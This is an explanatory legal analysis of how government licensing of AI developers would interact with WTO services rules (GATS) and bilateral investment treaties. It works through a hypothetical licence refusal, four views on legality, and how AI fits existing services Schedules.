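# AI developer licensing under international trade and investment law

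## What an AI developer licence is and which treaties it meets

An AI developer licence is a permission that a firm must hold before it may develop or supply specified AI systems. Governments license banks, insurers and nuclear operators in much the same way. States could also agree in a treaty (an AI agreement) to license AI developers or to recognise each other's licences. Each state that joined (a party) would need a policy towards developers from non-parties, and could choose to exclude them.

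A state that refuses a foreign firm an AI developer licence can breach treaty commitments it made long before anyone proposed to license AI. The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), the services treaty of the World Trade Organization (WTO), restricts how members may exclude or disadvantage foreign suppliers. Bilateral investment treaties (BITs), in which two states promise to protect each other's investors, usually allow an investor to sue the host government directly. No tribunal appears to have ruled on an AI developer licence, so lawyers must rely mostly on analogies with other industries.

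### Licensing the firm

Regulators can control AI at several points. An export licence for chips covers a shipment of hardware. Regulators can also control a training run, the long computation that produces a model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a path on which companies first notify the government of planned runs, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually perhaps wait for approval, as operators of rocket launches already do. Other schemes approve the finished product. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) uses the term "approval regulation" for government control over training, over the release of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and over customers' online access to it. Approval of a product can be separate from approval of its producer. In the paper's aviation example, the US Federal Aviation Administration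 certifies an aircraft's design and separately approves the manufacture of copies.

A developer licence applies to the company. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the fullest case for regulating at that level, with rules triggered by, for example, a firm's yearly spending on AI research or computing power. The paper takes no position on licensing, but argues that tests based on a model's properties go out of date. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. That same month, OpenAI released o1, which gained much of its ability from extra computation when answering, and o1-mini, a smaller version that beat many leading models at coding and mathematics but was almost certainly trained with less computation than the bill's threshold.

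What a government chooses to license also affects which treaty applies. Chips are goods, so trade in them falls under another WTO agreement, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. A company that sells access to a model looks more like a supplier of services, which are covered by the GATS. The legal difference between a model licence and a developer licence is one of degree, because the owner of a refused model can also complain. But refusing a developer can close its whole AI business in a country at once, while refusing a model stops one product.

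### Acts that can start a dispute

A foreign firm might contest at least five government actions under a licensing scheme: requiring a licence, attaching conditions to it, refusing an application, delaying a decision, and revoking a licence already granted. The GATS covers any "measure" affecting trade in services. The WTO's *The General Agreement on Trade in Services* (2022), an introduction by the organisation's secretariat, notes that this term includes laws, procedures and single administrative decisions. Another government could therefore challenge the licensing statute before any of its firms had applied for a licence. An investor seeking damages will normally need to show a loss, which is clearest after a revocation because the firm has by then spent money in reliance on the licence.

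In 2026, US government actions led to the withdrawal of some AI models and the delay of another. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them out of public use. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch about twelve days later. The think tank Center for American Progress argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that these steps amounted to licensing, although a presidential order of 2 June had expressly disclaimed any mandatory licence. That label is debatable, because neither company held a formal permit that it could lose. Both companies are American, and a firm ordinarily cannot use a trade or investment treaty against its own government, but the same treatment of a foreign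 developer would have raised treaty questions at once.

### Registration, reporting and current proposals

As of December 2026, no country appears to require a developer licence for general-purpose AI, though China and several US states each have part of such a requirement.

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Under Article 17, a provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, the regulator has treated registration as a condition of public launch. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) places the Measures among China's systems of safety assessment and content labelling. The Measures also cover foreign suppliers, and Article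 20 provides for technical blocking of services from abroad that break the rules. A company that does research but offers no public service falls outside them. The Measures therefore control a product's entry to the market, and a firm may meet the requirements for one service and fail them for another.

California, New York and Illinois regulate AI developers, but none of them requires an official finding that a developer is safe enough to operate. Their laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A large developer must publish how it manages severe risks and report serious incidents to the state. New York has also opened a register of large developers and, from 1 January 2027, will give them 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers,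 November 2026). Illinois will add yearly independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026). The advocacy group ARI complained in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* (mid-2026) that no existing law required a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk. Under trade law, a duty to report is a much milder measure than a licence, because a foreign firm that complies keeps its customers.

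OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful AI models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The political mood then turned against regulation, but it has now turned back. The current proposal closest to a developer licence is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would issue credentials to laboratories that want to work on "advanced" AI, decide what counts as advanced, and have complete access to the laboratories' data centres and software. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, instead describe a pause on advanced development until the agency has rules and "model review processes" in place, so at least some of the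 screening may apply to models rather than developers. They would also commit the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, with export controls among the tools.

Other American proposals license something else, or nothing:

- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*.
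- The FRONTIER Act, in the July version that Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) explains, would license the independent bodies that check developers.
- Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would give the government access to models before release but no power to stop them, as the law firm behind King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* reads it.
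- Officials in the executive branch are considering a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would bind every frontier developer, with appeals to a federal agency and then the courts, according to an article in Lawfare. If a firm could not operate after expulsion, membership would come close to a licence.

The bills lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would have to introduce them again.

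At the international level, AI developer licensing exists only in proposals. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) lists an institution that would certify national regulators among the common ones. Under a 2023 plan by Robert Trager and colleagues, such a body would certify whole jurisdictions, and its members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains embody AI from uncertified jurisdictions. The plan concerns goods and does not license individual firms, but it would make market access depend on whether the supplier's home state had met the international standard. This feature is the most likely to trouble trade lawyers.

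### How the GATS works

The GATS entered into force in January 1995 and binds every WTO member. It divides trade in services into four modes, according to where the supplier and customer are. Mode 1 is supply across a border, as when a developer abroad answers a customer's queries over the internet. Mode 2 is supply to customers who travel to the supplier's country. Mode 3 is supply through a commercial presence, such as a local subsidiary, and mode 4 is supply by people who enter the country to work. A large AI developer may well use three of these modes in one market by selling online, running a subsidiary and sending in engineers.

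A member's obligations depend heavily on its Schedule, which lists the service sectors it has opened and the limits it has kept. Members generally use a classification of 12 sectors and about 160 subsectors, and it is difficult to say whether AI development fits any of them. For each sector in its Schedule, a member makes separate entries for each mode of supply. An entry of "none" means that the member keeps no limits, while "unbound" means that it has made no commitment.

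These entries create two duties. Market access, under Article XVI, forbids six types of restriction unless the member wrote them into its Schedule: limits on the number of suppliers, the value of transactions or assets, the quantity of output and the number of employees; requirements about a supplier's legal form; and ceilings on foreign shareholding. Most of these are forbidden even if they do not discriminate, so a quota that treats local and foreign firms alike can still breach the article. National treatment, under Article XVII, requires the member to treat foreign services and suppliers no less favourably than "like" domestic ones, subject to any reservations in its Schedule. Identical rules can also breach this duty if they give domestic firms a competitive advantage in practice.

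Most-favoured-nation treatment (MFN) requires a member to treat suppliers from one foreign country no less favourably than like suppliers from any other. It applies in every sector that the GATS covers, even where the member's Schedule is blank. The WTO introduction reports that more than 90 members keep exemptions, but a state could claim these only when the agreement took effect or when it joined. A member that signed an AI agreement now could not simply add an exemption.

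The treaty also regulates licensing directly. In scheduled sectors, an authority must decide applications within a reasonable time, and Article VI restricts licensing requirements that lack objective and transparent criteria or are more burdensome than the quality of the service requires. This restriction covers only requirements that other members could not reasonably have expected when the commitment was made. Article VII allows a member to recognise foreign licences if it gives other members a chance to negotiate the same recognition.

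Only governments can bring complaints at the WTO, so a company that has lost a market must persuade its home state to act. The state may decline for reasons unrelated to the merits of the case. If it agrees, it requests consultations with the other government, and if these don't settle the dispute within 60 days, it can have a panel of trade experts hear the case. If the complaint succeeds, the panel recommends that the losing state bring its measure into line with the treaty, but the company receives no damages.

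### How investment treaties work

Under investment law, the company can bring its own claim against the state. More than two thousand bilateral investment treaties (BITs) are in force, and many trade agreements contain similar investment chapters. Their wording varies, so a conclusion about one pair of states may not hold for another.

A claimant must first show that it is an investor of the other treaty state, which for a company usually depends on where it is incorporated and sometimes on where its management or owners are. It must also have an investment in the host state's territory. Treaties tend to define "investment" broadly, to include shares, property and contractual rights. Many tribunals have also looked for the Salini criteria, named after an arbitration against Morocco: a contribution of resources, some duration, risk, and a benefit to the host economy. Kryvoi writes in *Technology-Based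 Disputes and Investment Treaty Arbitration* that data centres and long-term contracts may qualify, but that businesses with few local assets face a harder task. Whether data alone can be an investment remains unsettled. A developer that serves a country entirely from servers abroad may therefore have a trade grievance but no investment claim.

Most BITs protect investments only after they are made, and leave the host state free to decide which investors to admit. Some, including many that the United States and Canada have signed, extend the non-discrimination duties to entry, so a newcomer refused a licence has stronger grounds for a claim under those treaties.

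The investor can sue because the treaty normally contains the host state's consent to arbitration. It sends a notice of dispute and waits through a negotiating period, often six months. Some treaties also require it to try the local courts first, or to give up the right to use them. It then files for arbitration, commonly at the World Bank's centre for investment disputes (ICSID) or before a tribunal formed for the case under United Nations rules. Each side typically appoints one arbitrator, and a third presides. The tribunal would apply the treaty's protections, including limits on expropriation and a promise of fair and equitable treatment, which guards against arbitrary or inconsistent conduct. If the investor wins, the tribunal usually awards money.

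### The example of State A

A hypothetical case illustrates the legal questions. State A joins an AI agreement and caps developer licences at five. It grants one to Firm P, which comes from another party to the agreement. Firm N comes from a non-party. N already serves customers in A online and has put $400 million into a local subsidiary and data centre, but A refuses its licence application. All the states involved belong to the WTO, and A has a bilateral investment treaty (BIT) with N's home state.

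N's online sales are mode 1 trade, and its subsidiary is a commercial presence under mode 3. The subsidiary and the data centre are also very probably an investment under the BIT, so a single licence refusal can lead to claims in two forums.

| Possible claim | Who would bring it | What it would attack |
|---|---|---|
| Market access (GATS) | N's home state | The cap of five licences |
| MFN (GATS) | N's home state | Licensing P while refusing N |
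| National treatment (GATS) | N's home state | Any advantage for A's own developers |
| Licensing rules (GATS Article VI) | N's home state | Vague criteria, delay or needless burdens |
| Recognition (GATS Article VII) | N's home state | Denial of a chance to have its own licences recognised |
| Fair and equitable treatment (BIT) | N | The way A reached its decision, and any assurances it had given N |
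| Indirect expropriation (BIT) | N | Destruction of the value of the subsidiary and data centre |
| Discrimination (BIT) | N | Better treatment of P or of local firms |

N could also ask A's own courts or tribunals to review the refusal, since the GATS requires members to provide a procedure for such review. A would probably answer the treaty claims by invoking exceptions for public order, human life and health, or its essential security.

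N's case against A depends largely on why A refused the licence, which the example does not specify. If A had already issued all five licences, N would most naturally challenge the cap. If A refused because N's home state had not joined the agreement, N's case would focus on how A treated P by comparison. A could more easily defend a refusal because N failed a safety test that P passed, at least if both firms took the same test. If A later revoked P's licence, P could also bring an investment claim under any BIT between A and P's home state, unless the AI agreement had ruled that out.

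## Four views on whether licensing is lawful

Whether State A may refuse Firm N depends partly on the facts and partly on how one reads treaties written before anyone thought of licensing AI developers. Published opinion falls roughly into four positions, though hardly any of their proponents have written specifically about developer licences. Industry groups complain about regulatory thresholds, scholars discuss subsidies and sanctions, and the US government is mostly defending tariffs, so some of their arguments apply to licensing more easily than others.

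### Exclusion as a broken promise

The argument most hostile to licensing comes from companies that sell services abroad. *Rules of the Road* (2023), published by CCIA, a trade association of technology firms, argues that AI developers need to sell across many countries to recover their heavy investment. Governments have already promised national treatment to foreign suppliers in many service sectors, and they generally accept that these promises apply whatever technology is used, so AI services should benefit from them too. CCIA warns that a criterion that looks neutral, such as the computing power behind a model or the size of its training data, can become a "proxy for nationality" if it catches mainly foreigners in practice. On this view, a rule that shuts out foreign developers breaks the promise of national treatment unless the government can tie the rule to demonstrable risks.

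The Coalition of Services Industries' *Comments for the National Trade Estimate Report on Foreign Trade Barriers* (2025) apply similar reasoning to an actual proposal. Australia's Treasury has consulted on letting the government designate digital platforms for extra obligations. The coalition objects that only companies headquartered in the United States might meet the criteria. A developer licence triggered by computing power or research spending would invite the same complaint in any country where all the local firms fell below the threshold.

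*The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* (Aaronson, 2025) describes some officials who adopt discriminatory AI policies because business leaders press them to limit foreign competitors, and others who do so because they believe that only domestic suppliers can guarantee local control. The economist Joan Robinson applied the term "beggar-thy-neighbour" to policies of the Great Depression that benefited one nation at the expense of the rest. A licensing authority would be an obvious target for pressure from business leaders, because it decides case by case and can present almost any refusal as caution.

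These sources do not show that licensing is generally unlawful. Both associations advocate for exporters. CCIA also concedes that commitments have gaps and that governments may be tempted to call an AI service novel and therefore outside them, so it wants the commitments expanded. Aaronson's examples are mostly subsidies, data rules and export controls on chips. The article says that such policies "could" breach trade rules and that most countries have not adopted them. CCIA and Aaronson both accept that trade agreements contain exceptions for legitimate aims. The industry also has a non-legal objection. CCIA (2024) told a United Nations advisory body that rigid AI governance would be "premature and ineffective", which would count against even an even-handed licence.

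On this view, N's home state has a strong case. Because A has licensed P, it should have to identify a risk in N's systems that P's do not share. If A's only reason is that N's home state stayed out of the AI agreement, A has discriminated directly by nationality rather than through a proxy.

### Room for even-handed regulation

Other trade lawyers argue that the GATS restricts how a government treats foreign suppliers but does not require it to leave any service unregulated. Licensing is normal in services. Patients cannot easily judge the quality of a diagnosis, for example, so the state checks the doctor's training. Outsiders find it similarly hard to verify an AI developer's claims, and a system trained on data from one country may fail in another. These lawyers therefore conclude that a government that requires every developer to pass the same relevant test is regulating quality, and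 is not necessarily protecting domestic developers.

*Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies* (2021), a chapter in a book on AI and international economic law, argues that trade law may permit sanctions, meaning import or export restrictions imposed in response to another state's harmful use of AI. Non-discrimination duties apply only between "like" products or services. Consumers may see an AI product that threatens fundamental rights as unlike one that does not, and a state could then treat the two differently without discriminating. If the products are alike and the state breaches a trade rule, the breach may still be excused under the exceptions for public morals, essential security, and international peace and security.

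A safety licence depends on the firm's own conduct, so refusing one ought to be easier to defend than a sanction that punishes a firm for its government's conduct. But if A refuses N a licence only because N's home state has not joined the agreement, the refusal resembles a sanction on a state that may have done nothing wrong.

The hardest safety cases involve dangers that scientists dispute. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) counts AI's threat to human survival among them and argues that the precautionary principle, which lets a state act before proof is complete, could in theory still require regulation. If so, a licensing state would not have to wait for a disaster to show that its concern was genuine, but it would still have to explain why its particular licence suits the danger.

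Mishra argues in *Regulating artificial intelligence through digital trade agreements* that conflict between trade law and AI regulation can be avoided, but only if trade organisations become more flexible.

Some supporters of AI regulation doubt that the current exceptions are broad enough. An undated article on Bot Populi calls the WTO security exception "extremely limited" because it covers nuclear materials, military supplies and wartime policy but not, for example, AI that runs critical public infrastructure. This reading is too narrow, since the exception also mentions an "emergency in international relations", but the risk of an accident with a commercial model in peacetime still doesn't fit the wording well. *AI, Job Displacement, and the WTO*, an essay about protecting workers, finds that WTO rules prohibit many of the trade measures governments may want, or leave their legality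 uncertain. This finding applies only partly to licensing, because the general exceptions mention life and health but not employment. Australia's exclusion of the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G networks is a closer comparison. *Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies* cites several scholars who thought Australia would struggle to justify that ban at the WTO, even though its concern was national security.

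The outcome for N depends on whether it failed the same safety test that P passed. If A never assessed N, or refused it a licence because five other firms already held one, the argument for even-handed regulation does little to support A's position.

### Security as each state's own judgment

Successive US administrations have argued that a WTO member decides for itself what its security requires. USTR's *U.S. Integrated Executive Summary* (2022), a submission by the Office of the US Trade Representative in a dispute about goods, notes that "nothing" in the agreement prevents a member from taking "any action" that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The textual argument is that the words "it considers" leave the judgment to the member. The security exception in the GATS uses the same key words.

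In USTR (2025), the US government also argues that "only a Member may make" the assessments of what its security interests are, whether they are essential, and what protecting them requires. A later American paper, quoted in IELP Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026), adds that no government would withdraw a measure it believed its security required, so a ruling achieves nothing and draws a trade organisation into politics. The US government concludes that a panel should only record that the member has invoked the exception.

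Administrations of both parties have held this position. Under President Biden, USTR (2022) rejected panel reports against American metal tariffs, saying the WTO had "no authority to second-guess" such decisions. In March 2026, under President Trump, USTR's *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026) asked members to adopt an official interpretation of the exception that would also cover the GATS version.

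The two administrations may differ on what remedy the excluded country has. Biden's officials accepted that it could bring a non-violation complaint, which seeks compensation or some other adjustment for a measure that has upset expected trade benefits, even if the measure broke no rule. IELP Blog's *Questions about U.S. Trade Policy* (2022) reports that María Pagán, then the US ambassador to the WTO, called this "the available remedy". The security section of the March 2026 paper does not mention it. If that remedy were unavailable, a government could close its market on security grounds without owing compensation or any other adjustment.

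Few other governments agree with Washington. Akin Gump's *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* reports that most WTO members, and every panel that had considered the question, favoured at least some review. An opinion article in The Hill names only Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as supporters of the American reading. Governments are unlikely to settle the matter by negotiation soon. Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) described poor prospects of agreement in the wider reform talks in late October.

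The American position could also hurt American developers. Aaronson notes that the US government has complained that foreign AI regulation could distort trade. If every state judges its own security, any of them can exclude an American developer without explaining why.

On this view, A defeats the WTO claim by declaring that refusing N a license protects its essential security, even if A never tested N's models. N's home state might still seek compensation through a non-violation complaint. N's own claim under the BIT would depend on whether that treaty has a security clause and on the clause's wording.

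### Removing the conflict by treaty

If trade and investment duties come from agreements between states, the same states can change them by agreement. An AI agreement could therefore define how its licences relate to older treaties, for example through a waiver, a rule on recognising foreign licences, or a clause on which treaty prevails. Refusing a licence under those terms would not breach trade or investment duties, at least between states that had accepted the terms.

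Few writers on AI governance make this argument. Far more rely on trade restrictions to enforce an AI agreement without working out whether trade law allows them. The best developed example is the jurisdictional certification plan in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023). Its members could ban certain imports from uncertified states and refuse to export specialised hardware to them, and the plan could make both restrictions a condition of certification. This is attractive, according to Harack's *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (2024), because once each member has written the restrictions into its own law, governments would have to act together to stop enforcing them.

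Other proposals use similar pressure:

- GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* describes uncertified jurisdictions as "excluded from valuable trade relationships".
- *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests import restrictions on AI from uncertified countries, and compares them to the way states refuse flights from jurisdictions that lack certification from the international civil aviation body.
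- *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would have parties restrict exports of large quantities of advanced chips to states that had not met international safeguards.

These incentives work by putting outsiders at a disadvantage, which is much the same thing MFN rules exist to prevent. Harack lists "Not requiring a treaty" among the advantages of certification, and it may make certification faster to adopt. But it is a legal drawback, because without a new treaty each country would have to defend its import ban under the existing exceptions.

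Tech Policy Press' *Why Free Trade Agreements Are the Best Bet* proposes a smaller version of the drafting solution, which is to write AI governance into free trade agreements. The same partners would then negotiate market access and AI rules together in one text. The article considers a global AI treaty "improbable, if not impossible" because the United States, the European Union and China regulate so differently. The US government also wants more freedom to make such deals. USTR calls MFN unsuitable for the present era and asks the WTO to allow agreements whose benefits go only to the states that consent. A group of states that licensed each other's AI developers would gain from this change, but other WTO members would have to accept it first.

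In the example, A and P's home state can agree between themselves how A's licences should work, but their agreement cannot remove the claims of N's home state under the GATS and the BIT. It would still help A if the agreement allowed a firm from a non-party to qualify on its own safety record, because A could then show that N had a real opportunity to get a licence.

### Where the four positions part

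The disagreements come down to eight questions:

- Do existing services commitments cover AI developers? CCIA thinks that they generally cover AI services. The market access and national treatment claims of N's home state depend on the answer.
- Is a licence a test of quality or a limit on entry? Defenders of regulation have in mind a test that any competent firm can pass, while A's cap of five looks more like a quota.
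- May a state treat developers differently because of their home country? Plans that certify whole states depend on it.
- How much must a state prove before it can rely on safety? CCIA asks for demonstrable risks. The precautionary argument would let a state act while scientists still disagree.
- Who judges a claim of essential security, the state that makes it or the panel that hears the case?
- What can an investor claim? All four positions come mainly from debates about trade, and an answer that satisfies a WTO panel may not defeat N's claim under the BIT.
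- What does losing cost? A government that faces only a recommendation to change its law may take risks that it would avoid if it faced a large award of damages.
- Can a new treaty override an old one? States that have signed both can settle this between themselves, but N's home state has signed only the old one.

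## Whether existing services commitments cover AI developers

N's home state can claim market access and national treatment only in sectors that A listed in its Schedule, although MFN applies whether or not a sector is listed. Most Schedules date from the 1990s. N's home state must therefore show that N supplies a service, match that service to an old list of sectors, and persuade a panel that the commitment covers later technology.

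### Model access as a good or a service

A customer who uses a model through a website or a programming interface never receives the model. The customer sends text or data to the developer's servers, where the model processes it, and gets an answer back. This is hard to describe as anything but a service. *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade*, a 2026 article in the Journal of World Trade, concludes that classifying generative AI in general as goods is legally and strategically untenable, and it analyses national AI rules within a services framework. *Artificial intelligence and EU trade policy*, a study for the Dutch foreign ministry, also places digital services that incorporate AI within the GATS.

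Some AI services are free to users. Anuradha (2018), in *Technological Neutrality*, records that China once questioned whether Google's search engine fell within the GATS, because its users did not pay. The same objection could apply to a free chatbot, but it is weak because the GATS excludes only services supplied in the exercise of governmental authority. A company that earns its money from advertisers or subscribers is not exercising governmental authority.

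Downloaded weights are harder to classify as goods or services. A customer who runs the model on its own machines has a copy that keeps working if the developer goes bankrupt, which is closer to owning a product than to buying a service. But the file has no physical form, and the goods agreements were designed for physical things. WTO members have debated the status of downloaded software, films and books since the late 1990s without agreeing. If the developer ships the weights on a disk or inside a server, at least the hardware is a good. A developer that gives its weights away may also sell hosting or technical support, which are services.

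AI built into a product usually crosses the border as part of a good. Soprana (2022), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, considers a self-driving car, which could be seen as a vehicle with a transport service inside it. Some trade scholars have proposed a fifth mode of supply for services embodied in goods, but the GATS has no such mode at present, and Soprana thinks the goods rules would likely apply to the car. A ban on importing cars that contain an unlicensed developer's model would then raise questions under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. It might also fall under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which restricts discriminatory or needlessly burdensome product regulations. If the manufacturer continues to process the car's data on servers abroad, that processing looks like a service. Von Spankeren observes that connected devices have increasingly blurred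 the distinction between goods and services, because services now enable essential functions of the goods.

The GATS and the WTO's goods agreements can both apply to one measure. The WTO's Appellate Body accepted this in a 1997 dispute about European import licences for bananas, which affected both the fruit and its wholesalers. A developer licence applies to the firm whatever form its product takes, so N's home state could rely on the GATS for online access and on the goods agreements for devices.

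### Finding a sector

Most members based their Schedules on a 1991 list that takes its definitions from a United Nations statistical classification of the same year, the provisional Central Product Classification (CPC). Neither document mentions AI. Division 84 of the CPC, computer and related services, covers software implementation, data processing, databases and advice on installing hardware, with a residual category for other computer services.

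Soprana identifies two ways to place AI in this list. If AI is a service in its own right, it fits best under data processing, because it works by performing calculations on large quantities of data. If AI is only a component of another service, it should be classified under that service. Software that reads medical images would then fall under human health services, and an automated lending decision under financial services.

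Both approaches can be right about different firms. A clinic that uses N's model to read scans sells health care to its patients, while N sells computing to the clinic. Fifteen WTO members, including the United States and the European Communities but not China or India, made this distinction in a 2007 understanding on computer services, which Anuradha reproduces. They agreed that a computer service that makes another service possible is still a computer service, but that the other service falls outside the computer sector.

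The line is less clear when a developer sells directly to the public. A subscriber may ask the same assistant to translate a letter, explain a tax form and write a program. If each use determined the sector, one subscription would fall under many entries with different limits. China, for example, admits foreign translation companies only as joint ventures. Under the CPC's rules for such cases, the most specific description prevails, and a composite service is classified under the service that gives it its essential character. For a general-purpose assistant, the best candidate is probably the computing itself.

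Data processing also appears twice in the 1991 list, once under computer services and again under telecommunications, as "on-line information and/or data processing". Soprana applies the essential-character rule here and prefers computer services, because AI consists of computation and uses a network only to deliver the result. This seems right, but some governments regulate similar businesses as telecommunications. According to Anuradha, China regulates cloud computing, the rental of computing power and storage over the internet, in this way.

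### Old commitments and new technology

The leading case on how panels read old commitments is *China – Publications and Audiovisual Products*, brought by the United States. China had opened "sound recording distribution services" in its Schedule when it joined the WTO in 2001, but its domestic rules barred companies with foreign investment from distributing music electronically. China argued that its commitment covered only physical copies, such as compact discs. It said that online music platforms had appeared in China only in the early 2000s and that a tribunal should not add them to the commitment afterwards. The United States replied that the internet was merely a new way to deliver an existing service, and that members could not renegotiate their Schedules after every invention.

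The panel accepted that if a service was technically impossible or commercially unknown when a member made its commitment, evidence of this might help to interpret an entry. But the evidence went against China, because electronic distribution existed before China joined the WTO and China knew about it.

On appeal, the Appellate Body gave the technical history less weight. As Peng explains in *Data-Driven Platform as Service*, the Appellate Body reasoned that Schedules belong to a treaty with continuing obligations and no end date, and that China had used generic terms whose content can change over time. It had reasoned similarly in an environmental dispute, where it gave a modern meaning to the phrase "exhaustible natural resources" in a treaty some fifty years old. In a case about American restrictions on internet gambling, an earlier panel had also found that an unlimited commitment on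 cross-border supply includes every means of delivery.

These rulings help N's home state, because "data processing" is at least as generic as "sound recording". The 1991 definition also includes the rental of computer time, which resembles what an AI developer sells online. The United States similarly told WTO members in 2011 that cloud computing was in some ways a return to the early days of computing, when users worked on distant mainframes.

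However, music is an imperfect analogy, because a song is the same on a disc or in a file and only its delivery had changed. The CPC's examples of data processing include key punching, optical scanning and tabulation. A model that drafts a contract from a one-line request also uses computation, but the customer is buying something a data bureau could not have produced in 1991. A panel would have to decide whether this is an old service performed by better methods or a different service. Peng doubts that there is a sound technical way to make that distinction, and warns that the evolutionary approach, taken to an extreme, would automatically renew trade commitments for each generation of technology.

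### The argument that nobody bargained over AI

Anuradha objects to reading unforeseen technology into a Schedule. Members choose the sectors in which they promise market access and national treatment, and a member cannot sensibly open or limit something it has never imagined. India has argued at the WTO that existing commitments do not extend to new services, and China, Brazil and Ecuador have expressed similar concerns. South Africa, whose data processing entry has no limits, told a WTO committee in 2015 that most of the digital services under discussion had not existed or been imagined when members made their commitments.

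The objection is probably stronger for general-purpose AI than for the cloud services these governments had in mind. An assistant that gives medical and legal advice does work that states regulate closely, and few negotiators can have expected a data processing entry to affect those professions.

Anuradha also relies on the guidelines that negotiators used in 1993. Where supply across a border seemed technically impossible, as with haircuts, a member could enter "unbound" with an asterisk. If cross-border supply later became possible, the member still had no commitment. Anuradha infers that technical progress does not enlarge commitments automatically. But the practice also supports the opposite inference, because members could use it to protect themselves against technical change, and those that wrote "none" for data processing did not. Japan has gone further in recent trade agreements by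 reserving its freedom over services that its government did not recognise, and need not have recognised, when the agreement took effect. Such a clause would hardly be necessary if commitments already excluded unforeseen services.

Soprana tests AI against three definitions of a "new service" that the chairman of a WTO committee outlined in 1997:

- A service is new if the CPC does not list it. AI is not listed, but most AI services perform a function that is, and the residual categories can absorb much of the rest.
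- A service is new if the necessary technology did not previously exist. Soprana notes that businesses were already using expert systems, an early form of AI, in the 1980s. This is a thin basis for including today's developers, because those systems had very limited uses.
- A service is new if negotiators did not foresee it. Researchers had discussed AI since the 1950s, but Soprana finds it unclear how much the trade negotiators knew.

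The third definition favours A most but is the hardest to reconcile with the Appellate Body's reasoning about generic terms. WTO members have never agreed on any of the three.

Governments also tend to interpret services commitments in line with their interests. When the Trump administration moved against TikTok and WeChat in 2020, China claimed that American commitments on computer services, telecommunications and advertising covered both platforms, according to Peng. The United States had resisted a broad reading of its Schedule in the gambling case.

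Under existing case law, a commitment on data processing without limitations more likely than not covers a developer that sells access to its models online. A panel could still decide otherwise, particularly for services that replace a regulated professional.

### Four Schedules compared

Many WTO members have made commitments on data processing, and the WTO secretariat counted them in 76 Schedules in 2009. Their terms differ considerably, as the entries below for four large markets show. The American and European entries follow Anuradha's comparison of twenty members. China's entry comes from its accession terms, in the WTO's *Schedule of Specific Commitments on Services*, and India's from the WTO's *India* (1994).

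| Member | Entry | Online supply (mode 1) | Local presence (mode 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Computer services, including data processing | No limits | No limits |
| European Union | Computer services, including data processing | No limits | No limits |
| China | Data processing and tabulation; computer time-sharing | No limits | No limits |
| China | Software services; preparation of data for input | No limits | Joint ventures only, foreign majority allowed |
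| China | On-line data processing, under telecommunications | Subject to the terms for local presence | Joint ventures only, foreign share up to 50% |
| India | Computer services, including data processing | No commitment | Local incorporation, foreign share up to 51% |
| India | On-line data processing, under telecommunications | No limits | Local incorporation, foreign share up to 51% |

The table shows limits on market access for each sector, and some members add limits that apply to all sectors. China and India list no national treatment limits on local presence in these entries. A foreign developer that enters in the permitted legal form can therefore demand the same treatment as local competitors.

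Data processing is listed under both computer services and telecommunications, and the choice between them has opposite effects in China and India. A state complaining about China would want a panel to classify AI as a computer service, which China has opened without limits. In a complaint against India, it would prefer telecommunications, where India's 1994 Schedule left online supply open. If panels consistently followed Soprana's reasoning and chose computer services, foreign developers would have strong rights in China but no right to sell online in India. India later offered better access in computer services, according to its Department of Commerce, but the offer was conditional and creates no obligation.

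The American entry has a different weakness. The United States later proposed, in the *US Revised Services Offer*, to define its computer services by reference to the CPC. That offer was also conditional, and members never concluded the negotiations. A panel would therefore have to interpret the words of the original entry, though it could use the 1991 list and the CPC as aids.

The EU's broad commitments expose its own AI rules to challenge. In *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT*, Soprana (2024) examines the EU AI Act's ban on certain systems, such as those used for social scoring or to manipulate vulnerable groups. Soprana concludes that the bans could conflict with the GATS and the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, because they may restrict market access and discriminate between like AI products or services. Soprana thinks that the WTO rules must be adapted,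 or their application to AI clarified, but that this would be politically difficult. No other published analysis comes closer to addressing a developer licence, although a refused licence would shut a developer out more completely than the Act's bans, which cover particular uses and leave the developer free to sell everything else.

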